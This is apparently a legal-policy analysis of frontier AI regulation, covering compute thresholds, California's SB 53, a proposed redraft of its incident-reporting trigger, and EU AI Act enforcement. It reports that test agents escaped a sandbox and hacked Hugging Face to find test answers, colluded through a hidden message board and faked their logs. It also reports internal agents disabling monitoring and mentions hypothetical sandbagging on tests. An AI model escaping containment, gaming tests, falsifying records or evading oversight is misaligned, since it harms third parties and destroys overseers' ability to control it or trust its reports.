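Imprecision matters mainly for companies near the threshold. The developers most likely to build the riskiest models are usually well above it, so a wrong guess about utilisation won't put them below it. For the others, a drafter could adopt the fix that would have helped in New York and require every developer above, say, a tenth of the threshold to file an estimate and keep the supporting logs. An official could then question a filed figure instead of having to guess whether a developer should have filed one.

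### What counts as training

Even with a perfect count of computation, the law would have to define which operations belong to a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several disputes that the definition has to resolve. Training runs often crash and restart from an earlier saved copy, and the law could count the repeated work once or twice. A company might try a new technique that doesn't improve the model, and it may be unclear whether that work counts. If models eventually keep learning from use after release, much of the computation that serves customers might also count as training.

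The most important dispute is probably over distillation, in which a company uses a large model to teach a smaller one. Suppose a company uses 6 × 10^25 operations to train the large model, 2 × 10^25 to generate practice material with it, and 3 × 10^25 to train the small model on that material. The small model's total is 3 × 10^25 if only its own training counts, 5 × 10^25 if the practice material is included, and 1.1 × 10^26 if the large model's training is included as well. Only the last total exceeds California's threshold of 10^26, so people who agree on every measurement could still disagree about whether the small model is over it.

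The Commission has settled part of the question of coverage for its lower threshold. A smaller variant of a general-purpose model also counts as general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, The Stack reports. If the original took 3 × 10^26 operations, a third is 10^26, an enormous amount for a modification.

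A developer might also try to split a training run into stages, but the EU and California both add together the stages used to train the same model. Two stages of 6 × 10^25 operations would count as 1.2 × 10^26. Splitting works better if a company can move a stage to a subsidiary and claim that the subsidiary is a separate developer. A definition of affiliates can prevent that. *The Great American AI Act*, a U.S. House discussion draft, treats companies under common control through an intermediary as affiliates.

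A company can also leave computation out of its total. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that complicated definitions will tempt developers to keep models just below a threshold, and that regulators will respond by auditing how companies train models, at considerable cost to both and with little gain in safety. They also expect definitions to differ between states, so the same model could be over the threshold in one state and under it in another.

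### Whether computation still tracks danger

Compute thresholds rest on the assumption that models trained with more compute are more capable, and that more capable models are more dangerous. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will fail to identify the risky models. Hooker preferred thresholds that change with the models companies are releasing.

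OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024, shortly before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, strengthened the critics' case. OpenAI trained o1 to reason through a question before answering, and it did much better than other models at mathematics and coding without the enormous increase in training that many people had expected. Its performance also improved when it had more time to think, which uses computation after training and so doesn't count toward a training threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that computation during use was likely to contribute as much to capability as training did.

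Ball and Ramakrishnan write that the initial stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, once took roughly 99 percent of the training budget. By 2025 observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 percent, and many expected that share to grow. A developer that spends 9 × 10^25 operations on the initial stage reaches exactly 10^26 if the later stages are 10 percent of the total, and about 1.13 × 10^26 if they are 20 percent. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning toward its 10^26 threshold, so a developer near the threshold can cross it months after it thought training had ended.

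Smaller models leave a bigger gap in coverage. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out, and the mini models were unlikely to have reached 10^26 operations. Training methods also become more efficient. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every year, then in three years a model as capable as one trained today with 10^26 operations would need only 1.25 × 10^25. It would fall well below California's threshold but be just as able to help with a weapon.

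As chips get cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models cross a fixed computing threshold, so legislators amended SB 1047 to cover only models that also cost at least $100 million in computation. In the 16,000-chip example, 90 days come to about 35 million chip-hours, or $69 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. If the price halves, the same run costs about $35 million, and many more companies can afford it.

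These criticisms are stronger against a threshold that determines which models are covered than against one that determines which companies are covered. A company at the frontier has usually trained at least one very large model, even if some of its most useful products are small. If its duties then extended to all its models, it would not matter much that the threshold misses o3-mini. But the amendments to SB 53 excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, so a small but dangerous model can fall outside the law even when its developer is covered. A compute threshold would also miss an efficient newcomer that reached dangerous capabilities without ever training a large model, and extending the duties of existing frontier developers wouldn't fix that.

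### Other ways to decide whom a law covers

Lawmakers could apply a law to any model that can do something dangerous, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. This criterion would target the danger directly, but it is the hardest to check. Researchers disagree about which capabilities should worry people and how to measure them. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. Until a model is released, only the company can test it.

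Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather define the company than the model. In their proposal, the law would apply once a developer's annual spending on AI research, or on computation, passed a set amount. American law already regulates many financial and insurance firms as companies, partly because their products change too quickly to regulate one at a time. Duties could then extend to matters that have nothing to do with the size of a model, such as protecting secret training methods or stopping an employee from sabotaging safety systems. (Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House's science and technology office.)

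Basing coverage on a company's total spending on computation would avoid most disputes about what counts as training. The total includes initial training, later training, failed runs, practice material and the computation that models use when they run, so officials wouldn't have to decide which operations belong to which model. However, a cloud company with huge computing bills may only be renting chips to others, and the law would need to exclude that case.

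Research spending is easier to dispute. Suppose the threshold is $1 billion a year, and a large company spends $20 billion on all research. Its accountants attribute $800 million to frontier AI, while officials think the advertising team's work on language models brings the figure to $1.5 billion. Auditors are used to this kind of dispute, but the company controls the records, and a private company may not have to publish accounts.

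California combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. Officials can check revenue more easily than almost anything else about a developer, and the threshold protects start-ups from the cost of compliance. The committee's analysis lists raising it from $100 million to $500 million among the concessions to opponents. But a company can develop a dangerous model without selling it. A laboratory that raises $5 billion from investors, sells nothing and trains a model with 10^27 operations is a frontier developer under SB 53 but not a large one, so it doesn't have to write a safety framework.

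The EU combines a compute threshold with official judgment. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the company can contest this by showing that the model's capabilities don't justify it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. This corrects both wrongful inclusions and omissions, but officials have to assess capabilities, though only in disputed cases.

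| Trigger | What an outsider can check | What mostly the company knows | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The rough size of a run | Utilisation, duration and what the total leaves out | Small, efficient models |
| Dangerous capabilities | A released model's behaviour | Results for unreleased models, and how hard the testers tried | Models that nobody has tested properly |
| Spending on research or computation | Published accounts, if there are any | How the company divided the spending | Developers with low budgets |
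| Compute and revenue together | The rough size of a run, and often revenue | The details of training | Rich laboratories with few sales |
| Compute, plus official designation | The rough size of a run, and a released model's behaviour | The details of training | Models that officials overlook |

Every trigger in the table depends on the company's records, but a drafter can still reduce the gaps by joining two triggers with "or" instead of "and". Under SB 53, a company must meet both tests to count as a large developer, so missing either one excludes it. A law that covered any company above 10^26 operations or above a set level of spending on computation would include a well-funded laboratory with no sales. Most frontier developers would probably meet both conditions, so they would have little reason to dispute either.

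### Limiting what companies use computation for

The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, a California bill, would regulate computation itself as well as use it to decide when a duty applies. State Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill on December 7, 2026, with Attorney General Rob Bonta among its sponsors. The legislature has not yet considered it, and its wording may change. The bill mainly targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

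Large frontier developers would have to publish monthly reports showing how they divide their computing power between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could limit computation, require that a minimum share of it go to reducing risk, and delay or restrict a company's internal use of models that automate AI research. The office would first have to make findings and consider less burdensome options.

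News reports differ on how the limits would take effect. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a cap on the share of computing power that companies devote to self-improvement and a waiting period before they use a new model internally to train others, with the office adjusting both every quarter. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes powers that depend on a finding that AI is advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control. A cap in the statute would be easier to enforce because officials would only have to measure computing use, whereas developers could challenge a finding about the pace of AI in court before any cap applied.

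Coverage is also unsettled. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories but did not name them. Officials cannot look up which laboratories are moving fastest, so the bill will need its own threshold, with all the problems above.

"Computation used for AI research" is probably harder to measure than total computation. Total computation is a physical quantity, so an evaluator can check it by comparing a company's chip logs with its electricity bills and cloud invoices. These records don't show the purpose of an operation, and many operations serve two purposes. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. A company's engineers use its own model to write code much as customers do, but their code may be for the next model.

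Suppose a developer uses 100 units of computation in a month. It uses 50 to serve customers, 35 for training and experiments, and 5 for safety tests. The other 10 go to its own staff, whose AI agents work on projects ranging from payroll software to new training methods. If the company counts those 10 as ordinary use, research takes 35 percent. If an evaluator counts them as research, it takes 45 percent. The company would meet a 40 percent cap on research under the first count and exceed it under the second.

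Total computation is still useful here because the categories have to add up to it. If a company left research out of its report, the evaluator would find a gap between the categories and the metered total. To hide the research, the company would have to mislabel it, which leaves job records and false entries behind. The statute could also reduce disputes by classifying difficult cases in advance. For example, it could count all use by a company's own staff as research unless the company shows otherwise, and count any operation that changes a model's parameters as research regardless of motive. Such a rule would sometimes be unfair to safety researchers, who also train models, but an evaluator could apply it from logs.

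Another weakness of capping the *share* of computing capacity used for research is that the amount allowed grows with the company. A 40 percent cap lets a company with 100 units of capacity use 40 for research. If the company doubles its capacity to serve more customers, it can use 80. The companies with the most customers could therefore do the most research, and a company could raise its limit by selling its services cheaply. A limit on the absolute amount would avoid this problem, although officials would need to revise it as chips improve.

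A minimum share of computation for reducing risk would be the easiest limit to satisfy on paper. A company that had to use 10 percent of its computation for safety could relabel routine quality checks or run the same tests repeatedly. The evaluator could confirm that the computation happened without knowing whether it made anything safer. The waiting period looks more enforceable because the evaluator would mostly compare two logged dates, when a company finished a model and when that model started working on a successor. Companies would still argue about when a slightly updated model becomes a new one, so the law would have to define that too.

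Two other proposals would temporarily ban self-improvement instead of limiting it. California State Senator Jerry McNerney has introduced a bill for a temporary pause. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a similarly named Human Control Over AI Act in Congress, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties. A ban doesn't require anyone to calculate percentages, but it makes the definition of self-improvement even more important. AI already writes much of the code at the leading laboratories, and a prosecutor would have to show when that help became an offence.

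## Writing an incident-reporting duty: the California case

Seven months after SB 53 took effect, California officials decided that the break-in at Hugging Face was not a reportable incident. The reason was how legislators had worded the duty, which a drafter could word differently.

### What California gave up and what it got

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. Legislators softened SB 1047 before Newsom vetoed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes a June version that required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required only reasonable care. Eight of California's members of Congress still opposed the bill and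 told Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. OpenAI's leaders opposed it too.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | "Take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | "Write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework |
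| Shutdown | "The capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" | No such duty |
| Outside audits | A yearly "independent audit of compliance" | No such duty |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | "Within 15 days of discovering" the incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk" of critical safety incidents |
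| Maximum civil penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent | $1 million "per violation" |

SB 1047 contained checkable duties that SB 53 lacks, though people usually describe it as the strict and vague bill. A developer's safety protocol had to state its requirements "in an objective manner", with enough detail for a third party to tell whether the company had followed them. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and a senior officer had to sign a statement of compliance every year. An official trying to prove a lack of reasonable care could have started from those documents. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, which a company can do in very general terms.

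California's SB 53 is in force, and one of its penalties is broader than the main penalty in SB 1047, the vetoed bill. That penalty required harm or an imminent threat, so a company that only failed to publish its protocol would have faced little more than a court order. Under SB 53, a large developer can owe up to $1 million for a missing framework even if nothing has gone wrong. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

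The incident-reporting duty became narrower as the bill moved through the legislature. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), one of the changes made to meet opponents' concerns was to limit some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share California's definition of a critical safety incident but attach different requirements to it. New York gives developers 72 hours to report and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes the requirements in both states as stronger than California's. But shorter deadlines and larger fines don't apply to events that the shared definition leaves out, so any gap in California's definition also exists in the other two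 laws.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. To measure this accurately, it had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks, and it had confined the models to an isolated environment. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to leave the environment or to attack another company.

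Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on July 16, 2026. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own models were responsible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent report with Redwood Research in late August. According to Mission Local's reporting on the investigation, about 1,200 agents found a hidden message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs. The break-in injured nobody, and the known financial damage was limited.

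### Applying the four categories

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and Arnold and Llerena compared the break-in with each of them soon after OpenAI disclosed it.

Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, is reportable if it "results in death or bodily injury". The break-in hurt nobody, so it isn't reportable under this provision even if the agents reached any weights. Nor would a developer have to report under it that a foreign spy had copied its best model, until the theft led to an injury.

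Harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk" is also reportable. Arnold and Llerena read this as harm above the statute's thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion, and the break-in fell far short of both. They add that the government and the public would already know about a disaster on that scale and would learn little from a report.

Loss of control of a frontier model counts as a reportable incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The statute does not define loss of control. OpenAI had lost control of its agents in any ordinary sense of the phrase, but again there was no injury.

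The remaining category, deception, has three conditions. A model must use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", do so outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and do so in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the deception condition was arguable. The agents had bypassed restrictions and cheated on a test, but they might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. The faked logs that investigators described in August make deception much easier to argue. OpenAI could still say that a program has no intention to deceive, and the statute doesn't specify whether intention matters.

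KQED takes the law's condition about evaluations to exclude the kind of test that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion is narrower, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a controlled environment and never planned for an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the law's wording better, since "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer. But a company that switches off a model's safeguards and asks it to hack could argue that it was inviting the model to get around controls.

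Arnold and Llerena think increased risk is the hardest condition to meet. An AI agent that can hack on its own is more dangerous than one that can't, but most improvements in a model's abilities also raise the risk somewhat. The break-in itself fell far short of mass injury or $1 billion in damage.

The statute also doesn't specify whether to compare the risk after the event with the risk before it, the risk from older models, or the developer's earlier estimate. Suppose an expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from models of this kind at 0.1 percent before the break-in and 0.15 percent afterwards. The state's lawyers would call that a 50 percent increase, while the company's lawyers would call it one extra chance in 2,000. Either side could be right about whether the increase is "material".

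All three conditions must hold, which makes a violation much harder to prove. In a hypothetical example, an official estimates that the state has a 70 percent chance each of proving deception and of winning the argument about the evaluation, and a 30 percent chance of proving increased risk. If the three are independent, the chance of proving all of them is about 15 percent. Even if the first two were certain, the state would lose seven cases out of ten.

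A later OpenAI disclosure fits the deception category better. In October the company reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Agents doing ordinary work for a company's staff are not taking part in an evaluation, and disabling monitoring is close to what the statute describes, but the argument over increased risk would be the same.

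Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told the hearing on August 10 that the break-in fell below the threshold. The investigators had not yet published their account of the faked logs, but the risk condition alone could support his conclusion.

This duty is hard to enforce because its trigger depends on concepts that experts dispute, and because the company applies those concepts in private, before anyone else knows about the event. Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the judgment comes before the report. Officials need details of an event to judge whether it involved deception or raised the risk, and the report is meant to supply those details.

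### A trigger made of observable facts

A drafter could keep the 15 days and the short form, and replace the disputed concepts with facts that leave records:

> A frontier developer shall report any event in which a model that it is training, testing or using gets past an access control on someone else's computer system without the owner's permission. This applies whatever the purpose of the test and whether or not the event does any harm. The report is due within 15 days after an employee or contractor learns of the access or the owner complains to the developer about it, whichever comes first.

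An access control is a barrier such as a password or a network block, so a model that reads a public web page has not bypassed one. Requiring the *owner's* permission protects legitimate security work, in which a company hires testers to attack its own systems. It also lets someone other than the developer say whether the access was authorized. The developer's computing records show whether it was training, testing or using the model at the time.

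A reporting law needs to define when the deadline starts as carefully as it defines the incident. SB 53 gives a company 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident", and a company could say that it had not discovered one until its lawyers had decided that every condition was met. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, and Mission Local reports that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. A report would have been due by July 31 if the 15 days had started on July 16, and by August 5 if they had started on July 21. SB 1047 dealt with this problem by starting its 72-hour limit, at the latest, when the developer learned enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. The redraft uses two dated events instead, although a company might still dispute when an employee understood what a log showed.

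The redrafted duty also has a better chance of catching a company that stays silent. SB 53 covers cases where a model deceives its developer, and the evidence of that is mainly inside the developer. A break-in has a victim, who may have logs of the intrusion. SB 53 already requires the emergency office to accept reports from the public, so the victim could file one and an official could check it against developers' reports.

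### Testing the new wording

The table applies both definitions to the Hugging Face event and to five invented ones.

| Event | SB 53 | Redraft | Fact that settles it under the redraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Officials said no | Report | Hugging Face gave no permission |
| A coding agent deletes some of the developer's own files | No report | No report | The system belongs to the developer |
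| An agent's error floods a public website with requests and takes it offline | No report | No report | The agent got past no access control |
| An agent logs in to a former supplier's system with an old password that still works | No report | Report | The supplier's permission had ended |
| A model deliberately does badly on a test for dangerous abilities | Disputed | No report | The model entered nobody else's system |
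| A thief copies the model's weights and injures nobody | No report | No report | A person gained access, not a model |

Routine bugs meet neither definition. An office that receives reports of break-ins doesn't need reports of every crashed website, although the website's owner may well want compensation.

The redraft would cover harmless events like the old password, and an agent that does thousands of small jobs a day might cause many of them. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic and aggregated reports to keep the burden down. A statute could let a developer report an event in a quarterly list if the system's owner has confirmed in writing that it suffered no harm. Officials could check that from the letter without judging how serious the event was.

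The most worrying event that the redraft would miss is a model hiding its abilities during testing. A developer that believes the test result might release the model, which would have left no trace on anyone else's computers. The deception category was meant to catch this sort of danger, so a drafter should keep it and add the observable trigger as an alternative, joined by "or". Arnold and Llerena also recommend making loss of control and deception sufficient, but not necessary, to require a report. The theft of weights could have its own trigger, unauthorized copying, with no injury required.

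The redraft also leaves out break-ins by customers' agents, because the customer, not the developer, is using the model. Including them would make the developer report every criminal it knows is using its service to hack. That might be worthwhile, but it would be a much larger duty, better suited to monthly totals than to separate reports.

Any duty that begins when a company learns something rewards companies for not looking. A developer that keeps poor logs of its tests will have fewer events to report than a careful one. OpenAI has proposed requiring monitoring to fix this.

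Even with a better trigger, reports would contain little detail unless the statute also required it. Arnold and Llerena list what was still unknown about the break-in when they wrote, including how strong the isolated environment was, how the company's instructions had encouraged the behaviour, how long OpenAI took to detect it, and when it planned to restart testing. They would let a company file a simple notice while it is still dealing with an event and a fuller account afterwards. They would also let agencies write detailed rules and investigate, since officials often won't know what to ask until something has happened.

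Arnold and Llerena would go further and base reporting on whatever is most likely to change the public's or the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or signs of advanced abilities in biology or hacking. That is a sensible aim for an agency that can revise its guidance every year, but in a statute it would recreate the problem, because a company could sincerely believe that an event had not changed anyone's understanding.

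### Whether SB 1047 would have covered the break-in

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". The bill's reporting duty fits the facts better than SB 53's. Its listed events included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the "critical failure of technical or administrative controls", both of which describe what happened. The bill didn't require deception, and it didn't exclude evaluations from reporting.

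An event on SB 1047's list was reportable only if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". This wording raises nearly the same dispute as SB 53's, but in one respect it is harder to satisfy. SB 53 requires an event to demonstrate that the risk is higher, while SB 1047 required the event itself to increase the risk. OpenAI could have argued that the break-in only revealed an existing danger. The state would have replied that agents loose on the internet with stolen credentials are themselves an increase in risk.

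Wiener's case is stronger on the bill's other duties. Developers would have had to take reasonable care and protect their models from misuse, starting before training, so the attorney general could have asked whether OpenAI's test environment was good enough, with an auditor's report as a starting point. The main penalty would also have applied to violations that caused "theft or misappropriation of property", which might cover searching another company's systems for test answers. SB 1047 would probably have given the state more ways to act, but its wording doesn't guarantee that OpenAI would have had to report anything.

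Wiener supports the old bill but has also praised the new one, telling KQED in July that he and the governor had worked to produce a bill that was "meaningful and impactful". Newsom's office answered critics by pointing to SB 53, which a spokesperson told Mission Local "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The statute only partly supports this claim. It requires a yearly review of the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but not of the definition of a critical safety incident. The emergency office can substitute federal reporting standards for the state's, but it has no express power to rewrite the reporting trigger, so changing it would take another bill.

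### Arguments for a narrow duty and a wider one

The Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow duty by telling Mission Local that legislators never meant companies to report "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That is a fair reason to leave out stolen laptops and fake emails, which other laws and agencies cover. An emergency office that receives hundreds of minor reports may also miss an important one. But the Hugging Face event was unusual because the intruder was an AI model, and a duty to report only intrusions by models would leave out nearly all ordinary cybersecurity incidents.

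On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web, it wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require monitoring of those models for serious incidents and stronger security throughout development. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise" that party's private data.

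That definition is close to the redraft, but two of its words could cause problems. "Could" brings back a judgment about what might have happened, although it also catches near misses. "And" means that an intruder must both get past security and threaten confidential information. Mission Local mentions a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. OpenAI's wording might not cover agents that only alter a site and read nothing private. The redraft would cover them if they had got past an access control.

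The duty to monitor is the most valuable part of the proposal, because a company can't report what it never notices, but it is also the most expensive. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI-control company, who thinks such costs could form a "moat" protecting established firms from newer ones. OpenAI made much the same argument a year earlier, when it warned Newsom that early-stage teams often can't absorb compliance costs.

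The objection is much weaker against reporting than against monitoring. A short form costs a new company almost nothing, and SB 53 doesn't reach a start-up that hasn't begun training a model above its compute threshold. A drafter worried about competition could put the reporting duty on every frontier developer and the monitoring duty only on the large ones, which is how SB 53 already divides its duties. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group that supports stronger rules, welcomed OpenAI's specific request while mocking the company's earlier behaviour. The Next Web reported in August that the legislative session was almost over and it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

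Companies that disclose incidents voluntarily have another reason to want a clear reporting duty. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company that volunteers information can expect more scrutiny than a less cooperative rival. If the law requires every company to report the same events, reporting them no longer singles a company out.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August without waiting for a better definition. At the end of September, the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that he had ordered OpenAI to hand over information. Pennsylvania, which is not among the three states with a frontier AI law, joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's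 *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

On November 16, 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Bonta sued the company in San Francisco. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public. Boone reports that the complaint calls OpenAI a public nuisance, a long-established legal category for conduct that endangers the community, and its safety promises deceptive. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports an additional claim of unfair competition.

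Bonta called the break-in "only one of 80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI itself had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, Headwaters Wire reports, citing the complaint. The lawsuit also accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigations, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem and that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified.

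Neither Boone nor The Straits Times mentions a claim under SB 53. Such a claim might be possible, since the law penalizes misleading statements about catastrophic risk and failure to follow a published framework, and neither violation depends on the definition of an incident. But the law's penalty clause provides only for fines, while Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices he objects to. Those remedies matter far more to a company of OpenAI's size, and forfeiting profits makes the chance of getting caught count for more.

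The attorney general could turn to older law because SB 53's duties add to those under other laws and don't limit existing remedies. A drafter should keep a clause like that, since it lets the state act when a specialized definition turns out to be too narrow. The specialized law should itself also allow court orders, as SB 1047 would have.

The lawsuit relies on broad standards, and Bonta will have to prove that OpenAI's conduct was dangerous or deceptive. He has advantages that an official enforcing a duty of care before any harm would lack, including a victim, an identified cause and the company's own published accounts. But OpenAI can dispute what counts as an adequate safeguard, and the case may take years. A reporting duty with a clear trigger would have given the state a description of the event by early August, whatever a court later decides about blame.

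No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026. In February, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that the company denied it. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't look up whether any developer has filed one. The emergency office must publish anonymized totals every year, starting in January 2027. If the first total is zero, readers won't know whether developers had no critical safety incidents or had decided, as the state did about Hugging Face, that what happened didn't count as one.

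## Arranging for someone to check compliance

If California's first annual count of incident reports is zero, officials will need another way to find out whether developers had nothing to report. They can draw on six kinds of evidence, each with gaps.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company documents | What staff planned, tested and wrote down | Anything nobody recorded | The company leaves out or edits records |
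| Inspection by a regulator | How a model behaves, and what is in the logs and code | What happens after the inspectors leave | Too few inspectors, or too little access |
| Outside auditors | Whether practice matched the documents | Anything outside the agreed scope | The company chooses, pays or restricts the auditor |
| Whistleblowers | What managers concealed | Breaches that nobody inside noticed | Few people know, and they fear for their jobs |
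| Complaints from downstream companies | Missing documentation and faults in the product | Events inside the developer | The complainant depends on the developer |
| Records of computing use | How much computing a company did, and when | Whether the result is safe | Some chips are missing from the records |

The EU AI Act gives one authority, the European Commission, at least some access to all six.

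### The EU's duties and powers

According to the European Commission, a company whose model poses "systemic risk" has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations. Officials can easily check whether a notification arrived. The duty to reduce risk is much closer to a duty of care, because the Act doesn't specify how much reduction is enough.

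The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies some of the missing detail. Signing is voluntary, and most of the relevant companies have signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies that don't sign have to meet the same obligations in another way. OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments include reassessing risks after a serious incident, reporting cyber incidents, and adding safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

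The Code helps officials check compliance because it turns part of a vague duty into documents they can ask for. After an incident, a signatory should have a new risk assessment dated after the incident. If there is none, officials have a strong case without having to prove how dangerous the model was. The commitment on unacceptable risks is weaker because the company makes the first judgment about what is acceptable.

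These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order a company to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The €15 million figure is the maximum only for companies with turnover below €500 million, so a rich laboratory with no sales can be fined at most €15 million, however much it spends on training.

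Under Article 101 of the Act, the same maximum fine applies to a company that ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model. This may be the most enforceable part of the law, because a missed deadline for handing over documents can be proved by checking the request against the date, while proving that a company failed to reduce a systemic risk could take years. The European Commission's *Article 91* explains that each request must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, so a court can easily see what the company had to supply.

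### The first months of enforcement

The European Commission's AI Office supervises these companies and prefers to start with informal talks, which the Commission calls its "first tool of choice". Talks probably get more candid answers than a formal investigation would, but outsiders can't see what a company promised in them.

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Soares reports that they covered security, outside testing and monitoring of models after release. Mätzler adds that companies with systemic-risk models got extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes this as the Commission's first use of its new powers, a few weeks after several highly publicised security incidents at AI laboratories.

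On 11 September a Commission spokesman told reporters that the Commission could recall AI models "in extreme cases", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). In October, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen disclosed further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic Over Agents* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), relaying a Euronews report, explains that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

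By late November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that it wanted to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Four months after its powers began, the Commission could find out so little for itself that it still had to ask the companies to count their own incidents.

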